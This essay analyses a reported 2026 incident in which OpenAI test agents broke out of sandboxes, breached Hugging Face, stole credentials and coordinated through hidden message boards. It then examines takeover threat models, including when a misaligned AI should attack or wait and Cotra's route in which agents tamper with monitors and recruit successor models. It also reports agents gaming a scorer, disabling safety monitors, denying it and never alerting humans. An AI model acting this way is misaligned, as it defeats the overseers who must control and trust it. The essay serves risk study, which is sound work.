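### Earlier warnings and the attack on OpenAI itself

OpenAI had seen smaller incidents before July. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file for a training task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. On 26 May, agents reached the internet and used leaked Hugging Face logins to set up a relay there for sending web requests. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access. A month later, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory.

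A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity then grew until it knocked Artifactory offline on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had internet access and a new message board by the end of 8 July. They could do this without the old messages because OpenAI had trained the research model while such boards existed, and the training had rewarded this kind of behaviour.

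Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely accepts this. It had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It says the version it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

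The agents kept going after Hugging Face shut them out. On 19 July, some of them used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out of an isolated environment at OpenAI and take control of the machine it ran on. In a separate test run, agents based on a different unreleased model found a secret key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to make themselves administrators. Agents then gained full control of a research cluster that supported the sandboxes, and they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a cloud storage service.

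OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read the 956 secrets and took over the underlying machine. Within hours of stepping in, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model.

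The key from Artifactory was still in storage, so the new agents could continue the work of agents that were no longer running. The *R* model of an outbreak does not account for this, because in that model the danger is over once defenders have cleaned the last captured machine. To end an outbreak of this kind, defenders also have to find the notes, tools and credentials that the agents leave behind.

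### The attack and the five links

The first link held because the agents were capable enough to break into computers. Running on OpenAI's compute, they escaped a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that knows a great deal about AI.

The agents captured many machines but, as far as anyone has reported, did not run on them. OpenAI's technical report describes in detail what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, but neither it nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions a copy of a model running there. noze describes a set of self-restarting programs on eleven machines, but these carried out instructions written by models running at OpenAI. If OpenAI had ended every run, the programs left at Hugging Face would have received no new instructions.

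The agents were therefore never fully at large. The takeover of OpenAI's research cluster came closer to the second link, since it gave agents control of some of their developer's machines. OpenAI reports no hidden copies of a model there either. Agents trying to pass a test have less reason to make copies than agents trying to survive, so the lack of copies doesn't prove that these agents couldn't have made them.

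We can learn little from the attack about whether captured compute makes a system more intelligent, because the models' weights did not change during it. But it does show what many copies can do together. The message board let agents pool the computing budgets of separate tests, share discoveries and divide up the work. Some spoiled their own chances in the test to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of the same ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

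Individual agents still took the most important steps, one after another. One agent found the Hugging Face logins on Friday morning and discovered how to read the server's files 19 hours later. Hundreds of others then switched to the attack, and within hours one of them got a server to run its commands. The extra copies probably shortened that last step, but they could not begin it until the earlier steps had succeeded, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

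Copies also overwrote one another's work, and one asked for objections to a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Most importantly, more than a thousand agents shared the mistaken belief that a check existed and spent days trying to get around it.

The attackers also didn't have a long lead. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with safeguards, reproduced one of the main exploits. Repeating a method that another agent has posted is easier than inventing it, so this doesn't show that Sol is as capable as the research model. But OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

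The fifth link requires a system to be stronger than all the defences together, and the agents never faced them together. They got past OpenAI's controls and then Hugging Face's. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking another company, and Hugging Face didn't know where its attackers came from. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

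The two companies compared stolen credentials on 20 July and made the connection the same day. Other companies helped to close the routes the agents had used. Modal, the cloud service hosting the application the agents had taken over, cut off their access to it. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, repaired its software for all its customers. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the notes for one release list eight separate flaws that OpenAI is credited with reporting. These defences were far stronger together, but it took more than a week to combine them.

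### Agents that wanted a good score

The agents were trying to pass a test. A system seeking power might have behaved very differently, because it would have had good reason to copy its weights, keep its activity low and avoid knocking services offline. These agents experimented with falsifying records of their actions, mainly to mislead the automated scorer rather than people. The attack may therefore understate what equally capable agents could do if they were trying to escape permanently.

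The attack could also overstate how readily agents would cooperate in something worse. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected the cheating research to be useful and tended to help their peers. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from publishing private data. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have gone along with a more harmful plan.

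The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later tested how often its models would compromise computers during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This makes a repeat by ordinary customers' agents less likely, but developers often run research models without those protections.

### Did AI defence work?

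Hugging Face says AI helped it "match the adversary's speed". This fairly describes the investigation, which took hours instead of days, but not the defence during the attack, when the agents operated unopposed for most of a weekend.

Albergotti (2026) takes the opposite view in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, arguing that the idea of using friendly AI against rogue AI got a real-world test and "came up short". His evidence comes from METR's investigation, in which three investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case, an AI analyst played down the use of stolen credentials partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which meant the agents' own message board.

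This is a serious failure, but it happened weeks after the attack and is not evidence of whether AI could have stopped the attack. The investigators were also using one of the models involved to judge its own behaviour and that of its close relative. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. They also say they could not have examined so much material in the time without AI. Hugging Face used an unrelated model and reported no such trouble, but its analysts were decoding commands and listing stolen credentials, which gives a model less opportunity to make excuses than judging motives does.

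Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation that the attack felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was thinking of a takeover that begins inside an AI company. She was struck by the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how far they would go to deceive.

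Those facts are mostly about what agents will attempt, and they don't establish how agents would fare against everyone who opposed them at once. Nobody can check a figure of 50% when the length of the journey is unknown. The direction is much clearer, because the typical case known six months earlier involved a single agent editing a test or looking up the answers, while in July 700 agents worked together to break into another company for the sake of a test score.

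## Whether the first system to act would be one that could win

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in July could not have defeated everyone who might oppose them, and they weren't trying to. The first system able to break out, the first to try to take power and the first able to succeed might be three different systems. The claim that the first capable agent at large would be decisively smarter than its opponents assumes that the first system able to break out could also win.

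Whether it could depends on how ability rises. Suppose that on some scale of ability, breaking out takes 100 points, defeating the combined defences takes 130, and the best model gains one point a month. The two abilities then arrive two and a half years apart. If a new model takes the lead every two months, about 15 leading models in a row will be able to break out but not to win. A single jump from 99 points to 130 would give both abilities to one model, and the first agent to escape could then win. (The score needed to win would also change as the defences got better or worse.)

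Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments. In October he still classed full escape and the infiltration of an AI company as hypothetical. The ability to break out has therefore appeared before the ability to do either of these, as the gradual picture predicts. A later model could still gain the remaining abilities all at once.

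### Systems that act too early

If many systems can try for power before any can succeed, some will probably try and fail, and their failures will warn people. Sceptics of AI takeover sometimes call this the Leeroy Jenkins principle, after a player in a famous video-game clip who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning.

Suppose a thousand AIs are secretly preparing to take over, and each needs ten years to be ready. Their estimates of that time average ten years with a standard deviation of two, so most guess between eight and twelve. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, typically after about three and a half years, when it has had only about a third of the time it needs. With ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about seven years, and with three, after about eight.

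This argument assumes that the AIs make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably make nearly the same guess, so they would count as one forecaster. The argument depends on how many different models are plotting, and there may be only a few. A careful AI could also add a few years to its estimate in case it is wrong, but one careless AI would be enough to alert everyone.

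Competition gives even a careful AI a reason to hurry. If each AI wants the world arranged in its own way, other AIs threaten it as much as people do, including its own next version if the developer has changed its goals. Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, and that it must then beat all its rival AIs in a contest that each is equally likely to win. If the number of rivals grows by half each year, the AI's overall chance rises by a third each year, so it should wait. If the number triples each year instead, its overall chance falls by a third each year, so it should attack now, even though it will almost certainly fail. The AIs that improve most slowly therefore have the strongest reason to attack early.

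The July agents also took more risks when they had little to lose. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra describes how some of them rigged their answers to send information about the scorer to the message board when submitted. Submitting ended an agent's own run, so only the others benefited. The agents that did this usually had little of their computing budget left. The agent that invented the scheme backed out of a riskier version when its own turn came, because it thought this was too likely to ruin its result. These agents were risking only a test score, so the example is weak evidence about how an AI would behave with more at stake.

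### Do failures alert people?

The failures so far have attracted attention. By May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* includes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 test runs. It also reports that OpenAI had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. A month later METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI and published his statement as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

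But people can respond only to failures they hear about. Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) describes models under test that read confidential records at several Indian organisations. None of the victims noticed, and the government learned of the break-ins because the AI companies chose to report them. In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI seems to have known for months without saying so. Researchers later found that the agents had used at least ten more sites in the same way, Reuters reports in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026).

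A long series of harmless failures might also make people less alert, as false fire alarms do. Later models could learn what to avoid from published accounts of failed attacks.

### The case for waiting

Daniel Kokotajlo and others reply that an AI able to do serious damage should also be able to see that attacking too early would fail. It would wait, and the only AIs to attack early would be too weak to frighten anyone. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, goes further in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He suggests that an AI's best strategy may be to "do absolutely nothing": behave perfectly while people make it more capable and put it in charge of more things. People would then have no failure to learn from.

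Waiting is also risky, however, because defenders and rivals improve too, and the AI may not last long enough to benefit. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of success today and would have a 5% chance in a year. If it has only a 10% chance of lasting the year without being found or replaced, waiting gives it a 0.5% chance overall, and it does better to attack now. If its chance of lasting the year is 40%, waiting gives it a 2% chance, and it does better to wait. In general, an AI does better to wait if its later chance of success, multiplied by its chance of lasting until then, is higher than its chance of success today.

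By this rule, an escaped copy should act soon, because its developer has far more hardware and will keep pulling ahead. If an AI stays inside a company, its developer improves its position but also eventually replaces it. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's leading model changed from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then to GPT-6.2 Astra. An AI that cares about its own survival can't plan ten years ahead if it will be replaced that quickly.

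Replacement matters much less to an AI whose successors share its aims, because it can leave the takeover to a later model. So the reply that AIs would wait is strong only if aims persist from one model to the next. They might persist because developers train successive models with similar methods, but developers also change those methods when a model misbehaves.

The argument for early attacks also has a gap, because an AI with a 1% chance of success can decide never to attack. That may be its best choice if it gets some of what it wants by cooperating with people.

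### What a model of war adds

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of human wars to this choice in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. War destroys a share *d* of them, and side A wins what is left with probability *p*. A therefore expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to only 1 − *d*, so some division of the resources would leave both better off than fighting. If A's chance of winning is 50% and war destroys 20%, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both should prefer any division that gives each more than that.

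A deal becomes impossible if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and an AI and people each think they have a 70% chance of winning. Each side then expects to get 56% of the original total from war, and no division can give both of them that much. At that level of loss, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

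Goldstein expects AIs and people to disagree widely about who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war, and a benchmark score doesn't convert into a chance of victory. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent, and so see no reason to offer it anything.

Expected growth in the AI's power can cause a war even if both sides agree about the odds. Suppose the disputed resources yield 100 units this year and 100 next year, and a war in either year would destroy 20% of what is left to collect. The AI has a 10% chance of winning today, so people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 200 = 144 units from attacking now. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 80% next year, it will then insist on at least 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 of that year's units. Keeping the peace would therefore give people at most 100 units this year and 36 next year, which is less than they can expect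 from attacking now. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 150 units and the AI 50 to war, but the AI can't credibly promise to keep it, because next year it will be strong enough to demand more.

If the AI's chance of winning will rise only to 45%, it can insist on only 36 units next year. People could then get up to 164 by keeping the peace, so they have no reason to attack. Goldstein cites work on human wars that also finds bargaining can survive gradual shifts in power better than sudden ones. He gives Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example of an attack meant to prevent a shift in power.

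An AI that understands this has reason to hide how fast it is improving, and to strike first if it thinks people are about to shut it down. The model therefore supports both sides of the dispute about waiting, since an AI should wait if it expects to grow stronger unnoticed and act if it expects people to find out soon.

Goldstein applies the model only to AIs of roughly human-level power. He leaves out systems that would lose almost nothing by fighting people, because they would have no need to bargain. A decisively smarter agent would be one of these. The model also assumes that people know they have an opponent, because they can't bargain with an AI they believe is on their side, or launch a preventive war against it.

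### Would the defenders' AIs defend?

AIs may soon provide much of the defenders' strength. Suppose the combined defences have 100 units of strength, 90 from AI systems and 10 from people, and the attacker has 15. The attacker should lose badly. But it could gain the advantage without becoming any smarter. It would be ahead by 15 to 10 if the defenders' AIs did nothing, and by 105 to 10 if they joined it.

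Copies of one model might all decide not to help, or to change sides, at the same time. Suppose a plot needs a thousand agents, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it to a human. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 1 in 23,000. If they are so alike that they all make the same decision, that chance is 99%.

The July attack was closer to the case where they all decide alike. Cotra says in the interview that the agents hardly ever considered notifying a human, and that when they did consider it, they always decided against it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, thinks this was partly because they shared a model and had received nearly the same instructions. Humans have some protection against conspiracies because they grow up separately and think differently, and copies of a model lack this protection.

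An AI can also fail as a defender without trying to help the attacker. Commercial models did so when they refused to help Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called the AI analysis in METR's investigation "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

But AIs with different aims would have good reasons not to trust one another. Suppose two AIs that cooperate against people each end up with a 50% chance of final control. If only one betrays the other, it gets 60% and its partner gets 10%. If both betray, each gets 20%. Each AI does better by betraying its partner, whatever the partner does, so both end up with 20%. An AI could also report its partner to people, which would remove a rival and make people trust it more.

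AIs would struggle to find reliable partners. If they recruited one another by email, an investigator could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. They might try to prove their intentions by letting other AIs inspect their internal workings, but developers could use the same methods to inspect them. Karnofsky thinks the need for AIs at different companies to coordinate could be one of the main obstacles to a takeover. He also suggests that several careful companies could use their own AIs to find and counter rogue ones.

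The July agents cooperated more easily than these arguments suggest. They mostly obeyed one another's orders to wait, go ahead or stop, and let particular agents control access to shared equipment. Agents based on a different model continued the work a week later. But both models came from OpenAI, and an agent could help others cheat without giving up its own goal. Cooperation would be harder between AIs that each wanted sole control of the world.

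Patel argues that this is a reason to train many models independently, since a model with a different origin is more likely to report a plot. Cotra doubts that open models could keep the leading ones in check, because they would be much less capable. If both are right, the most useful monitors would be the leading models of rival companies, provided the companies allowed the monitoring.

### Cotra's route to takeover

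Cotra's alarming estimate that the July attack was more than halfway to a takeover refers to a route that starts inside an AI company:

1. Agents inside the company start a hidden group that no human has approved. It might consist of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 agents.
2. The group interferes with the logs, monitors and security tools that could reveal it.
3. The company keeps training better models. The group recruits them by sending them instructions, or corrupts their training data so that they share its aims.
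4. The company hands over more of its work to these models until the group controls the company's operations and the development of future AI.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same models, which gives the group a way to seize hard power, meaning weapons and other physical force.

The hidden group can start without a decisive advantage. It only has to survive in one company, and it gets stronger because the company keeps improving its models. The company pays for the hardware, so the group doesn't have to capture outside computers. It faces the combined defences only at the last step, when many of the defenders would be using the company's models.

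The agents also don't have to start out wanting to rule the world. The July agents had fixed budgets and, as far as the investigators could tell, no way to launch more agents. Cotra thinks that if they had found a way, they would probably have started a hidden group to help them cheat. Such a group might later treat its own survival and growth as goals.

The conditions for the fourth step are already developing. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power spent on writing internal code grew a hundredfold in about six months. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code by June 2026. A company could still use AI for most of its programming while keeping people in charge of the important decisions.

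On this route the group has to stay hidden for a long time. If the company has a 5% chance of finding it in any given month, the group has a 54% chance of staying hidden for one year but only a 16% chance of staying hidden for three. If newer models help it hide and the monthly chance of discovery halves each year, the three-year chance rises to 34%. Patel thinks AI may not begin improving itself rapidly until the 2030s, which would give people much longer to look. Cotra agrees that more time would help, but isn't convinced that doubling it would lead to the group's discovery.

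Ordinary mistakes could also help the group hide. AI agents already do careless work and make strange errors, so staff who notice a missing record or a bad analysis may not suspect sabotage.

### The six-month forecast

In late August 2026 Cotra predicted, in a passage Platformer quotes, that leading agents would "likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", or by about the end of February 2027. She was predicting when agents could covertly complete the first step and keep the group running. She did not predict a takeover within six months.

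One objection is that OpenAI's precautions in July were unusually poor, and that companies can improve theirs within six months by isolating tests properly and monitoring every run. Cotra accepts that the difficulty depends on a company's security and says she doesn't have enough information to judge it fully, but she expects agents to succeed unless security improves dramatically.

The July agents were also bad at avoiding attention. Those that took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July set off the company's alarms. Cotra replies that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and barely thought about people. The models behind them can write convincingly about human relationships, so they probably understand people well enough to deceive them. She argues that if the agents had read that humans would check their work, they might have put the same effort into fooling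 humans. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved.

Other critics object to saying that agents have motives at all. Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful human comparison that hides other problems. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who said the agents in Anthropic's incidents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." Cotra answers that people also talk about what a company wants, because it helps them predict what the company will do. In any case, the first step doesn't require lasting desires, because a hidden group could persist if each new agent followed instructions left by earlier ones.

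Events since August partly support Cotra. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that in October two of the company's agents switched off or weakened tools meant to catch misbehaviour, and that one then denied it. OpenAI could not say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, scripts to copy outgoing emails secretly.

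These were individual agents, and OpenAI found out what they had done. The incidents show that agents sometimes interfere with monitoring, which the second step requires, but not that a group of them could stay hidden for months. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AIs still seem fairly bad at concealing their misbehaviour from human reviewers.

Patel suggests that the first step may already have happened. The Peak quotes his view that the public evidence is "totally consistent" with agents having set up lasting hidden groups inside OpenAI after 12 July. But that evidence is equally consistent with no such groups existing, and OpenAI has reported none. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so it can't settle the question.

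By early December, no developer had publicly reported a lasting hidden group of agents. This doesn't refute the forecast, which has almost three months left to run and is about what agents could do, whether or not they have done it. A successful group would also be hard to detect. Outsiders could test the forecast better by examining the companies' internal models and security again, as METR did in February and March and tentatively planned to do in late 2026.
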